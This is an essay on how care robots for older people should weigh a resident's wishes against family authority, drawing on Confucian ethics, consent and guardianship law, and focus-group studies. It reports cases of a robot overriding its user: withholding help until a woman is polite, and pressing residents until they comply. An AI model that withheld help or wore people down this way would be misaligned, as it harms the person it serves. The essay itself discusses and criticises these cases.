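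In *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, clinicians describe a patient whose relative seemed to dominate her decisions, and note that many people give great weight to what their families want. Their test is whether family pressure leaves the patient free to disagree. Saying "You can't give up now" usually does, but credible threats and abuse may not. *Patient Participation in Decision-Making During Nursing Care* is stricter about professionals. It treats "tough persuasion", in which staff use their greater power to push a patient into agreeing, as damaging to relational autonomy even when staff mean well.

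The difference makes sense, because a patient can shout back at her sister more easily than at the nurse who controls her painkillers. A care robot resembles both the sister and the nurse. It may repeat a daughter's worries in a friendly voice, but the institution may own it, and it can keep asking indefinitely. A daughter's urging is tolerable because she can listen to the answer and change her mind, which the robot can't do. Designers should therefore hold the robot to the stricter standard, even when it is relaying the family's words.

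A request can also act as a threat, even when made calmly, if it comes from someone who pays for the person's care. Chinese health insurance often covers only part of the cost of serious illness, and Sixth Tone's *The Backstory of China's Real-Life 'Farewells'* reports that relatives who help to pay tend to feel entitled to decide. A mother whose son pays for her room may agree to his camera because she fears losing the room. Her agreement is weak evidence of what she wants unless she could have refused and kept the room.

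### Filial piety and care robots

Arguments about who decides usually assume that the older person's wishes are reasonable. Elder, in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots for Geriatric Patients*, asks what a robot should do for an older person who treats others badly. Her main example is Nina, a 70-year-old woman whom Draper and Sorell invented for interviews about Care-O-bot. Since a stroke, Nina has shouted at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to work for her. Her robot won't help until she says please and thank you, and she wants it reprogrammed.

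Draper and Sorell sided with the robot because politeness would help Nina return to ordinary social life. Elder thinks this reason is too narrow, since it would no longer apply if Nina were dying and had no social life to return to, even though her relationship with her daughter would still matter.

Elder turns instead to filial piety, which in the texts she uses is a duty of care, not obedience. The legendary king Shun married without asking his abusive parents because he knew they would refuse and his bitterness would then spoil his care for them. Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, held that a good child disobeys when obedience would endanger the parents, disgrace them, or lead to an uncivilised life. Elder concludes that a robot may protest at abuse. Protesting protects the carers and helps the older person to be a decent parent, which is part of her own good.

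How long a care robot should keep objecting depends partly on how Confucius's advice about gentle objection is translated. On the usual reading, children should not go against parents who won't listen, which supports a robot that raises a matter and then drops it. Elder reports another reading, from the philosopher Yong Huang, on which children should not go against their own purpose and so should keep objecting gently. That reading supports a robot that raises the matter again the next day, just as gently.

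A critic can ask who gave the robot the right to decide what counts as bad behaviour. Elder suggests that it might respond to insults with "that's not nice!", which many people of 70 would find insulting. Withholding help is worse, because the robot may control whether a woman can reach a glass of water, while a daughter who scolds her usually doesn't. Elder answers that who should object varies between families. Sometimes it is the daughter, a doctor, or a robot, whose objections may do less damage to the relationship. That advice is sensible for one household, but it doesn't give a manufacturer a general rule.

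Other Confucian arguments deny that a robot can fulfil a filial duty, because the duty belongs to a particular child and includes respect and affection, while a robot only produces the signs of them. Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, are more accommodating. They match three levels of robotic care, "shallow", "deep" and "good", to the traditional duties of supporting, pleasing and respecting one's parents. But they warn that the emotional relationship with a robot is an illusion, that robots can turn older people into objects, and that it is unclear who is morally responsible for the care. They conclude that robots should help children fulfil their duties, not replace them.

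The usual Western defences of care robots don't address this concern, because a son may still have failed his widowed mother even if a robot makes her less lonely and respects all her rights. Confucians can easily accept some robots, such as a lifting aid that leaves a daughter with enough energy to sit and talk to her father, but not a talking doll that lets her stop visiting. The argument is weaker for people who have no children, or whose children are dead or estranged, because refusing them a robot won't make anyone visit.

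Even if the robot is the daughter's tool, it doesn't necessarily follow that it should do whatever she says, because she still has a duty to respect her mother when she uses it. For example, if she would be ashamed to read her mother's diary, she shouldn't have the robot summarise it for her.

### Is autonomy only a Western ideal?

Fan's argument relies on a contrast between East Asia and the West. Nie (2012) argued in *The Fallacy and Dangers of Dichotomizing Cultural Differences* that the contrast is wrong even for its best-known example, whether to tell patients they are dying.

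Chinese doctors now routinely tell the family, not the patient, about a serious diagnosis. But Nie found evidence of Chinese doctors telling patients directly over at least twenty-six centuries. In the West, ancient medical texts and the American Medical Association's 1847 code advised concealment, and direct disclosure became standard only in the 1960s and 1970s or later. Nie suspects that modern Chinese concealment comes partly from the older Western practice.

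Nie also cites surveys from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan in which the great majority of patients wanted the truth, even about a terminal illness. Most medical professionals in these surveys also said they would want to know if they were the patient. Fan had written that most East Asian people think patients should not hear a terminal diagnosis. Nie and Fan could both be right, because people often want the truth for themselves but would keep it from a relative. If so, the custom of withholding a diagnosis reflects what relatives want and is poor evidence of what patients want.

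A reviewer for BMJ's *Book Review* (2012) objected that Nie's history sometimes treats behaviour as if it were a value. A doctor at an ancient court who told a duke he was dying may have had reasons unrelated to respecting the duke's choices. The surveys have limits too, since a patient who wants to know her diagnosis may still want her family to choose the treatment. But Nie's moral argument doesn't depend on the history. In a longer chapter, he argues that doctors ought to tell patients the truth even if the practice were foreign to China, and defends this with the Confucian virtue of truthfulness. He also wants families to have some input on how doctors handle the information.

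The economist Amartya Sen made a similar case about politics in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). In the 1990s, some Asian governments defended authoritarian rule by claiming that "Asian values" put order before freedom. Sen replied that no single set of values could cover Asia, home to about 60 percent of humanity. Confucianism was never the only tradition in China, and Confucius himself advised telling a prince the truth even if it offended him.

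Sen also questioned the Western half of the contrast. He separated the idea that freedom is valuable from the idea that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle defended freedom for free men but denied it to women and slaves. Equal freedom is a recent idea everywhere, so Asians need not treat it as foreign on the grounds that Europeans have always held it.

Sen's argument has limited force against Fan because Sen was discussing citizens and governments. He even cites a story in which Confucius praises a father and son who conceal each other's wrongdoing, to show that loyalty to the family can conflict with obedience to the state. Someone could accept Sen's argument and still think that families should decide for their members.

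European attitudes also vary more than the contrast suggests. Akabayashi and Nakazawa recount how Antonella Surbone, a doctor who had learned American medical ethics, found those ethics hard to apply in her native Italy, where people often took "autonomy" to mean isolation. Fan himself mentions that some European nations more or less share the East Asian approach to telling patients the truth. Some Italians would therefore support a family-centred rule for robots, and some Chinese people would oppose it.

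The modern principle of individual autonomy did develop in particular places, and its defenders sometimes mistake their own habits for requirements of reason. But where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is right. If local origin counted against individual autonomy, it would count equally against family determination, which Fan had to reconstruct from texts that don't state it.

Relativism, the view that moral principles are valid only for the culture that holds them, also helps a designer less than it seems to. If the right rule for a robot depends on the resident's culture, somebody has to decide which culture that is. An 82-year-old woman in Leeds may have grown up in Hong Kong, joined a Methodist church and quarrelled with her brother for forty years about their father's care. Letting either her or her children decide which culture is hers would already settle whose wishes prevail.

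### When she asks her son to decide

Many people try to reconcile the two principles by saying that a woman who lets her son decide is exercising her own autonomy. The American bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino held that patients must decide how much autonomy to exercise, and that the amount can vary between cultures. *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect for Autonomy* similarly concludes that respect for autonomy is compatible with decisions by families. It reaches this conclusion by specification, which means spelling out what a general principle requires in particular circumstances.

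Akira Akabayashi and his colleagues developed the idea for Japan. In what they call the family-facilitated approach, relatives talk to the doctor and often decide about treatment, although the patient has never formally appointed them. Akabayashi and Nakazawa reason that doctors respect a patient's autonomy when they fulfil her preferences, and that a patient who sees herself mainly as part of her family is likely to prefer that the family decide. On this view, letting the family decide respects her autonomy, and her tacit consent gives the relatives their authority.

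The word "tacit" is the weak point, because a patient who says nothing may trust her family, fear them, or never have been asked. The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan objected that, without a closer look at how Japanese families and doctors make decisions, it is hard to tell whether anything protects patients from coercion. Akabayashi and Nakazawa replied that she had misread them as universalists and that their approach excludes undue family influence, but excluding it by definition doesn't help a nurse recognize it on the ward.

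The first step is doubtful too. If a waiter brings me the soup I would have ordered, he has satisfied my preference, but I haven't chosen anything. Similarly, if a robot correctly guesses that a resident would want her son to decide, she still hasn't chosen that, so the robot should ask her.

An explicit request avoids most of these problems, provided she understands what she is handing over, could have refused, and can take it back. Some Chinese staff already work this way. A nurse told Zhao and colleagues that when a family won't accept a patient's wishes, the team asks the patient whether he wants to name somebody else on his authorisation letter, which he can change as long as he is competent. An oncologist on another team turns away patients whose families want to hide the truth from them to the end.

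Even so, delegation doesn't fully reconcile the two principles. On Fan's view, the son's authority comes from belonging to the family, not from his mother, so she can't withdraw it. If she can dismiss him, she still has the final say. *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint* uses the term *selves-rule* for a Confucian alternative to self-rule. This comes closer to a real compromise because it calls for respecting the consent of both patient and family. But it has the same problem as two vetoes, since someone still has to decide what happens when only one of them consents.

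The arrangement can also fail if the son does not want the job, or if he decides based on what he would want for himself. *對自主的再思考*, a Taiwanese article on relational autonomy, welcomes the family's place in ideas of autonomy but warns that deferring to the family can favour patriarchal authority and put harmful pressure on patients. Its author reviews living organ donations for a hospital ethics committee, which checks donors for signs of coercion before accepting that they have chosen freely. When a robot's setup screen says "My family decides for me", there should be a similar but smaller check, ideally with the family out of the room.

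### What the robot should do about the tablet

The table applies these writers' principles to the woman who refuses her blood-pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy and asks the robot not to tell her daughter. None of the writers discusses this case.

| Position | The refusal | The daughter | The nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorell and Draper | Accept it, unless the danger is serious | Tell her only with the mother's permission | The same, though the theory doesn't cover care homes |
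| Fan, family authority | Treat it as a matter for the family | Tell her first | Tell them what the family decides |
| Fan, two vetoes | Accept it, since treatment needs the mother's agreement | Probably tell her, since she can't use a veto on something she doesn't know about | Tell them what mother and daughter agree on |
| Relational autonomy | Ask about it, then accept it | Help the mother to tell her | Involve them openly, because they can help with the dizziness |
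| Elder | Question it gently, and more firmly if the danger grows | Do whatever preserves trust between the two | Let them raise it if that would strain the family less |

Only the family-authority version of Fan's view would let someone overrule the refusal on an ordinary evening. The main disagreement is about who should know of the refusal. Fan puts the daughter before the nurse, the reverse of what most care homes would expect. In the Confucian thinking that Zhao and colleagues describe, privacy belongs to the family as a unit, so the daughter is an insider and the nurse is a stranger.

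The robot should ask the woman why she doesn't want the tablet, tell her once what it is for, and accept her answer. It should record her refusal and her reason, and tell her that the nurses will see this. It should not alert her daughter, but should offer to help her phone or message her daughter.

The nurses should know because the drug can cause dizziness, which can lead to a fall, and a doctor may be able to change the dose. Telling them leaves the decision with her. But it reduces her privacy, so she should hear about this rule when she moves in, before she has confided anything.

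The case for telling the daughter is stronger than Sorell and Draper allow. She was frightened last winter, and another stroke would change her life as well as her mother's. But a nurse can judge tonight's risk better than she can. The daughter can also still be told about the tablet tomorrow, whereas the mother can't make it private again once the robot has shared it. If the mother agreed in March to alerts about missed doses, her instruction tonight should suspend them. The daughter's app should then show that the alerts are off, and the robot should warn the mother that her daughter may notice.

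This answer gives the mother the last word over her daughter, and Fan could fairly complain that it treats a nurse as closer to the mother than her own child. The best reason for it is that a mother who wants her family to decide can still have that by asking, while under family determination a mother who wants privacy can't get it by asking. Fan would reply that this reason already assumes the mother's choice is what counts. He would be right, and no rule for the robot is neutral between individual choice and family determination.

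If she refuses again the next evening, the robot should accept that too and leave any further persuasion to people. When her refusals reach the number a clinician has set for this drug, a nurse or doctor should talk to her about the risk of a stroke, check that she understands it, and encourage her to bring her daughter into the conversation. If she understands the risk and still refuses, her decision should stand.

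If the mother has asked her daughter to manage her medicines, the robot should tell the daughter the same evening that her mother refused the tablet. It still shouldn't pressure the mother to take it on her daughter's behalf. Every few months, it should ask the mother in private whether she wants to keep the arrangement.

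## Checking whom the law allows to decide

A designer who decides that the mother or her family should have the last word still has to check whether the law allows it. A robot that takes instructions about somebody's care has to work within laws on medical consent and guardianship that legislators wrote for doctors, relatives and courts.

In England and Wales, the main text is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. In China, it is Article 1219 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), on consent to medical treatment. South Korea has a narrower act, in force since 2018, on ending life-sustaining treatment for dying patients. Japan's Civil Code contains adult guardianship rules, which parliament revised in June 2026. All four countries have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 commits them to recognising disabled people's equal legal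 capacity, meaning their standing to make legally recognised decisions.

| Regime | Who decides while she can | What relatives may do then | Who decides once she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | She does, even unwisely | Advise her, if she wants advice | An attorney she appointed or a court's deputy; otherwise those caring for her, in her best interests |
| China | She does | Consent to major treatment in her place if explaining it to her is "inappropriate" | Close relatives for major treatment, a guardian for most other matters |
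| South Korea, dying patients only | She does, in a written plan or directive | Nothing in her place | Relatives report her wishes or, if nobody knows them, decide unanimously |
| Japan | She does, under court rulings | No statute gives them a veto | No general statute says; doctors usually ask the family |
| UN convention, Article 12 | She does | Support her | She still does, with support, on the UN committee's reading |

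### While the resident can still decide

Under the English act, staff must presume that a resident has capacity. She lacks it for a particular decision only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. If the woman refuses her tablet because it makes her dizzy and has forgotten the conversation by breakfast, she may still have had capacity when she refused.

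A single "has capacity" box in a robot's settings would therefore be a mistake. The same woman might be able to refuse a tablet but not to sell a house, or be clear-headed at ten in the morning and confused at midnight during an infection. The act also forbids staff to infer incapacity merely from her age, or from behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. A robot's score from a chat about shopping could prompt a nurse to assess her, but it can't replace the assessment. The robot might be more useful in helping her decide, because staff must take all practicable steps to help her before they conclude that she can't, such as explaining the tablet in simple words at her best time of day.

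Many families arrange a lasting power of attorney, a document in which someone appoints another person to make decisions for them. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections* confirms that a daughter who holds one for her mother's welfare has no authority over the tablet while her mother has capacity. That restriction doesn't apply to powers over money, so a daughter with financial power of attorney could properly pay for the robot from her mother's account and still have no right to set its medication reminders. A setup screen with only the question "Do you hold power of attorney?" would not distinguish between the two powers.

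Article 1219 of the Chinese code also puts the patient first. Medical staff must explain her condition and treatment to her, and they need her explicit consent for surgery, special examinations and special treatment. If explaining is impossible or inappropriate, they must inform her close relatives and obtain their consent instead. The National People's Congress' *Law on Basic Medical and Health Care and the Promotion of Health* (2019) follows the same order. A 1998 law required doctors to inform patients "or their family members", without ranking the two, so Chinese law has since given the patient more priority and does not make family determination the general rule.

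Article 1219 doesn't define "inappropriate", however, which leaves relatives a good deal of room. A daughter might persuade a doctor that it would be inappropriate to tell her frightened mother about a tumour. The code counts spouses, parents, children, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren as close relatives, but the article doesn't specify whose consent counts when a son and a daughter disagree. Chinese lawyers argued over similar wording in the earlier tort law, and over what a hospital should do when relatives make a choice that may harm the patient.

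Japan reached a similar starting point through its courts. In 2000 its Supreme Court upheld damages for a Jehovah's Witness whose doctors had given her a blood transfusion during surgery. They had not warned her that they would do so if they thought it necessary, so she had no chance to refuse the operation.

### When she can no longer decide

English law gives the next of kin no general power to decide. If no attorney or deputy has authority over the matter, whoever provides the care acts in the person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values and, where practicable and appropriate, consult carers and others interested in the person's welfare. The daughter's views matter mainly because she knows her mother. The Medical Protection Society's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for doctors, adds that a patient with nobody to consult may qualify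 for an independent advocate.

The act protects carers from liability if they took reasonable steps to check the resident's capacity and reasonably believed they were acting in her best interests. A robot can't hold a reasonable belief in the sense the act requires, so a person has to make that judgement before the robot acts on it. This matters most when a robot restricts movement. If staff use one to block a doorway, that counts as restraint even if the resident doesn't resist. Staff must reasonably believe the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate to that harm.

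The *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* lets a close relative consent to major treatment under Article 1219 without a court first declaring the patient incapable. For guardianship, it ranks the spouse first, then parents and children, then other close relatives. It also lets an adult choose a guardian in writing beforehand, so a mother could pick her niece over her daughter. A guardian must respect the person's real wishes as far as possible and stay out of matters the person can still handle.

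If a dying patient can't speak and left no documents, the Korean act lets two relatives act as witnesses by giving consistent accounts of what she had long wanted, which two doctors must confirm. If nobody knows what she wanted, her close family decides for her, but they must agree unanimously and two doctors must confirm the decision. A wish she confided to a Hyodol doll would not be an advance directive, because she must make one through a registered institution. The recording might still help her children remember what she wanted.

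Japanese guardians mainly manage property and contracts, and most lawyers there think guardians can't consent to medical treatment. The 2026 reform replaces three types of guardianship with a single "assistant", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. The assistant's powers will vary from case to case, and support can end even if the person's capacity has not returned. The change takes effect within 30 months, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise Guardianship, Will Systems as Population Ages* (2026), so the old system may last until late 2028. After that, an assistant might be authorized only to sell a flat. A robot that unlocks all its settings for anyone registered as a guardian would give that assistant powers that no court had granted.

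### The dispute over substitute decisions

The UN committee that monitors the disability convention thinks countries should abolish most of these arrangements. In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), it interpreted Article 12 as requiring countries to replace regimes in which someone else decides on the basis of a person's "best interests" with support for the person's own decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. The committee also rejects mental capacity tests as a reason to deny anyone legal capacity, because in practice people with disabilities are the ones tested.

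Some governments disagree with the committee. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. Critics of the committee point to people in a coma or with advanced dementia, for whom somebody has to choose. Calling that person a supporter may only hide who is deciding. The committee replies that the supporter's aim matters. A daughter who asks what her mother would want may reach a different answer from one who asks what is good for her mother. The English act requires carers to consider the person's wishes but doesn't make those wishes decisive, so it remains on the critics' side.

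A British ruling has complicated the dispute. A care home that confines a resident may be depriving her of her liberty, which requires legal authorisation. From 2014, the courts asked whether she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. They also treated someone without capacity to decide about her care as unable to validly consent to confinement, as the government explains in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the 2014 test and held that such a person can give valid consent, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026).

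The ruling seems close to Article 12, since it gives legal weight to the resident's own feelings about where she lives. Yet three charities that intervened in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their alarm is understandable, because a resident who counts as consenting can lose the independent checks that come with a deprivation of liberty. A home might now cite her cheerful conversations with a companion robot as evidence of consent, but that evidence would be weak if the maker designed the robot to cheer her up.

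### The tablet in Leeds and in Hangzhou

Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablet lives in a care home in Leeds. She has capacity, so neither the nurses nor her daughter can override her refusal. The nurses may see the record because they are caring for her. Under the common law of confidentiality, they generally need the woman's agreement to tell her daughter, with exceptions such as serious danger to others. British data protection law also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If the alerts depend on consent she gave aloud, she should be able to stop them by telling the robot.

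Chinese law leads to nearly the same result in a home in Hangzhou. The clause on relatives' consent covers surgery, special examinations and special treatment, not an ordinary blood-pressure tablet. The Civil Code requires medical institutions to keep patients' information confidential. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health data as sensitive, generally requires separate consent where consent is the basis for using it, and lets people withdraw that consent. These laws offer little support for making the robot report every refusal to the daughter on the theory that Chinese families decide.

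The robot would have to behave differently if the news were worse. Suppose a scan shows that the woman has a brain tumour, and she asks the robot for the result. In Leeds her doctors can withhold it only in narrow circumstances, such as when telling her would seriously harm her health, so the robot should help her get an answer from them promptly. In Hangzhou a doctor may have judged it inappropriate to tell her, informed her daughter instead and obtained the daughter's consent to an operation. The robot should then refer her question to the doctor without revealing the result. It needn't lie to her, since Article 1219 doesn't require anyone to invent a harmless diagnosis.

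Now suppose she has a major stroke and can't weigh information about treatment. In Leeds, the daughter could consent to an operation for her only if she had legal authority, for example as her mother's attorney. If the daughter had no such authority, the robot should pass her views to the clinicians but not record them as consent. In Hangzhou, her approval as a close relative could itself be the consent the hospital needs. A robot that handles consent forms in both cities therefore needs a different rule in each for whose approval completes the form, even if it treats a refused tablet the same way.

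### What rules for AI and robots add

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a maker can break the rule without intending to.

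The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a robot that forces older people into activities and causes them serious psychological harm. The guidelines add that the ban does not target assistive robots in general. A doll that pleads twice with a woman to take her tablet is very unlikely to break the ban, but a robot that keeps a frightened man awake night after night until he does his exercises might. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold for harm, although the guidelines recognise that a lesser harm may be significant for an older person.

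The act mostly leaves other laws to determine who may decide. Recital 29, in the act's explanatory preamble, protects lawful medical practices such as physical rehabilitation, for example when the patient or her legal representative has explicitly consented. National law determines who that representative is.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It also moved machinery to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write AI safety requirements that apply by August 2028. Many robots that only chat and give reminders may avoid the high-risk category because, under the regulation's preamble, functions solely for user assistance or convenience are not safety functions. None of these rules protects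 the woman in Leeds, because Britain is outside the EU.

An international standard for eldercare robots, IEC 63310, has existed since January 2025. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards for electrical products, published it as *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), where "AAL" means active assisted living. China's market regulator said the country led the drafting, as reported in Xinhua's *China leads global effort with intl standard for elderly-care robots* (2025). Karmactive's *China Leads Global Standardization of Elderly Care Robots Amidst Soaring Aging Population* (2025) reported that a Chinese and a Korean expert jointly convened the working group.

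The standard developed under Chinese and Korean leadership has headings on noise, usability, reliability, privacy, reminders and emergency alarms, among other things, but none on family authority, consent, refusals or whose instructions the robot should follow. Its scope excludes safety requirements and medical robots. The introduction refers to "AAL users (including AAL care recipients)", so the user need not be the person receiving care. A maker could meet a usability requirement with an app that the care recipient's daughter finds easy to use. The standard's stated aim is independent living, which is not the same as autonomy.

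### Where medical consent law stops

Medical consent rules don't cover everything a care robot does. Article 1219 binds medical staff, not a company whose doll reminds someone to drink water. The English act covers care as well as treatment, but mostly when a person lacks capacity. A sleep sensor or camera in the bedroom of a woman who has capacity instead raises questions of privacy, contract and ordinary permission. European and British data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, so a daughter who installs her own camera may be exempt, though the company that stores the footage isn't.

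Staff also don't always follow the law. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2014 that paternalism in health care and fear of risk in social care had kept the English act from being widely put into practice. A robot programmed to follow the act exactly could conflict with how staff usually work in the home that bought it, and a manager may be tempted to change its settings.

Sometimes the law permits what looks like a breach of a patient's rights. The 97-year-old man in eastern China had told his doctors he didn't want a breathing tube, but he got one because his son insisted. Once he could no longer respond, Article 1219 allowed staff to seek consent from his relatives, and China has no national law that makes an earlier refusal binding. In England, a written, signed and witnessed refusal that applied to the tube would have bound the doctors, but a spoken one would only have been strong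 evidence of his wishes. A refusal spoken to a care robot would not have been binding in either country.

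## Asking residents, relatives and staff what the robot should do

The law in both Leeds and Hangzhou protects a competent woman's refusal of a tablet, but it doesn't determine how many times a robot may bring the tablet up again, or whether it may mention her daughter when it does. To find out what residents, relatives and staff think, a designer has to ask about these details. Asking whether they would like a care robot won't help. In the Kyung Hee survey, older Koreans most wanted safety checks in the bathroom, but someone who wants those checks could still be angry if her son received the results.

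A useful question describes a disagreement and asks what the robot should do about it. An interviewer might ask a resident: "You tell the robot you don't want tonight's tablet because it makes you dizzy. Your daughter has asked to hear about missed doses. What should the robot do?" The interviewer can then change one fact at a time, such as making this the fifth refusal in a row or saying that the daughter pays for the robot. If the resident changes her answer at the fifth refusal, the designer learns that a setting might need to change at that point. Asking "Would you like a robot to remind you about your tablets?" mostly measures whether people like reminders.

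It also helps to ask about actions before values. Nearly everyone favours both safety and respect, so having people rate them on a questionnaire may produce high scores for both and no guidance on what the robot should do.

### Four methods and their typical errors

Researchers can discuss scenarios (short stories about a conflict) with one person in an interview or with several in a focus group. In a vignette experiment, they randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story and compare the ratings to see whether a changed detail affects people's judgement.

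| Method | What it can reveal | Typical error | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion of a scenario | Which facts people consider relevant, and compromises the designer hadn't thought of | The story builds in the researchers' idea of the conflict | Ask first about a disagreement from the person's own life |
| Interview | One person's reasons, fears and exceptions | She says what she thinks the interviewer or the care home wants to hear | Send an interviewer from outside the home, and ask what she did last time |
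| Focus group | How people bargain and what changes their minds | Confident speakers set the tone, and silence looks like agreement | Keep residents, relatives and staff apart, and collect private answers first |
| Vignette experiment | Whether one detail changes people's judgement, and by how much | Healthy strangers judge an imaginary patient, and the average hides those who disagree | Include residents, and publish the spread of answers |

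A company with little money should probably start with a dozen interviews with residents. An experiment is more useful once those interviews have shown which details are worth varying.

### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

Sorell and Draper had argued on philosophical grounds that a robot should normally put its user's autonomy first. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reported the views of 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The ACCOMPANY project held 21 focus groups, nine in France and six in each of the other two countries. Nine of the groups were with older people, six with informal carers such as relatives and friends, and six with paid carers.

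Each group discussed four people who live with a Care-O-bot. One was Nina, whose robot won't help until she is polite. The others were new:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved about. She ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window, then tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend about once a month. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.
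- Louis, 75, plays online poker through the robot and won't let it report his falls. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law took turns looking after him.

Most participants tried to reconcile the two sides before choosing between them. Older people suggested compromises, informal carers relied on persuasion, and paid carers talked about negotiating. One paid carer wanted Marie to be able to change the times of her walks. Persuasion can easily turn into trickery. A French participant, for example, suggested that Frank's daughter open the forum and pretend she had pressed the wrong button.

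If no compromise worked, older people tended to think that the person's own wishes should prevail, and informal carers accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers conceded less, and one in Britain would have told Louis to accept fall alerts, "else we can't support you staying at home any more". A tired care team might well feel that way, but Louis's agreement would then be weak evidence that he wanted the alerts.

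Participants often put autonomy first, except when there was serious danger. The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help after a bad fall, even if Louis had told it not to. Participants would give him time to get up, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. They would also let him choose whom the robot called, as long as he chose someone. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had previously supposed.

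Participants were more willing to let people press Marie than to let a robot do it. Some liked that a robot never gets tired of asking, but others thought it could wear her down until she complied, which they considered coercion. They also worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch water. Many wanted a person to do the persuading.

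The priority given to autonomy is Draper and Sorell's interpretation of long conversations, and they deliberately didn't count how many people held each view. They wrote the stories to create conflicts among their own six values, which they acknowledge almost certainly biased the results. They also coded the English transcripts themselves, partly by looking for those values. Other researchers coded many of the French and Dutch transcripts, which helps, but they used the same scheme. The exception for falls is more convincing because it went against the theory Draper and Sorell started with.

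### Disagreements about monitoring and about who speaks for the family

In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) examined the same discussions for conflicts between older people and their carers. Many participants thought that Louis's poker was his own business, and some paid carers suspected his family of protecting their inheritance. Yet some older participants sympathised with the family, so designers can't assume that older people will always take the older person's side. One in France pointed out that the children "have to pick up the pieces afterwards", and one in Britain imagined Louis losing his house.

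The groups of older people were the most open to a robot that passes health information to professionals, even though they were the people it would monitor. Some of them still objected strongly, and one called it "Big Brother-ish". The older groups were also more comfortable with nurses seeing the information than with relatives seeing it. One older participant in Hertfordshire thought the daughters-in-law should hear about falls Louis couldn't get up from, but about nothing too personal. Paid carers worried that the robot would monitor them too.

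A British paid carer suggested that Marie and her nurse look at a printout of the robot's records together. That would be less humiliating than having the robot announce that she had ignored it three times. It would also let her explain that she was afraid of falling, which a list of missed walks wouldn't show.

Participants distinguished between members of the family. Louis's daughters-in-law bring his food, clean his home and wash his clothes, but many participants wanted his sons to make the decisions. Some said this was because the sons were blood relatives. Others thought that Louis would listen to his sons more, or that a man could more easily help him if he fell in the shower. Jenkins and Draper suggest retelling the story with the sexes reversed, which could help distinguish between some of these reasons. An app with a single "family contact" field could give control to a son who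 rarely visits, or to a daughter-in-law whom Louis would not have chosen.

Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests should sometimes outweigh the older person's, and give gambling debts as an example. The fall is a better example, because Louis's daughters-in-law spent days looking after him as a result of a setting he had chosen. That extra work gives them a good reason to hear about serious falls, but hardly any reason to know how much he lost at poker.

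### A refused therapy session in a Swiss nursing home

The people in ACCOMPANY's stories live alone. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) instead studied a nursing home in Switzerland, where a robot would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

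In the interviews, researchers went through the robot's work one step at a time. For each step, they first asked open questions about what mattered, with and without a robot. They then laid out 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked people to choose three and explain why. They also held two focus groups, one for staff and a bystander and one for residents, who watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

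All the groups agreed that a resident who tells the robot she isn't going to therapy today has the final say. But every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge from the person's manner whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up on these cues.

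A designer could easily miss this disagreement by asking only who should decide. Everyone could tick "the resident" on a form, and the designer would still not know whether the robot should accept her refusal at once or argue for five minutes. The residents didn't call for encouragement as the others did, but their answers don't show that they opposed all of it. The designer should follow up by asking them how much they would tolerate.

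Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone, but a caregiver thought safety should come first for people who can't judge the danger. One resident said this was because they didn't want to burden the robot too much. Interviewers should follow up on an answer like that, because the resident may want to be alone or may just be showing consideration for a machine that doesn't need it.

Confidentiality was harder to settle. One resident was convinced that the robot would keep everything it was told confidential. Caregivers agreed in general but made an exception for residents' physical and mental condition, and therapists wanted to know when residents refused therapy. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot ask for consent before sharing health information. They also propose that it notify staff when someone refuses therapy, which would disappoint a resident who wants the refusal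 kept private.

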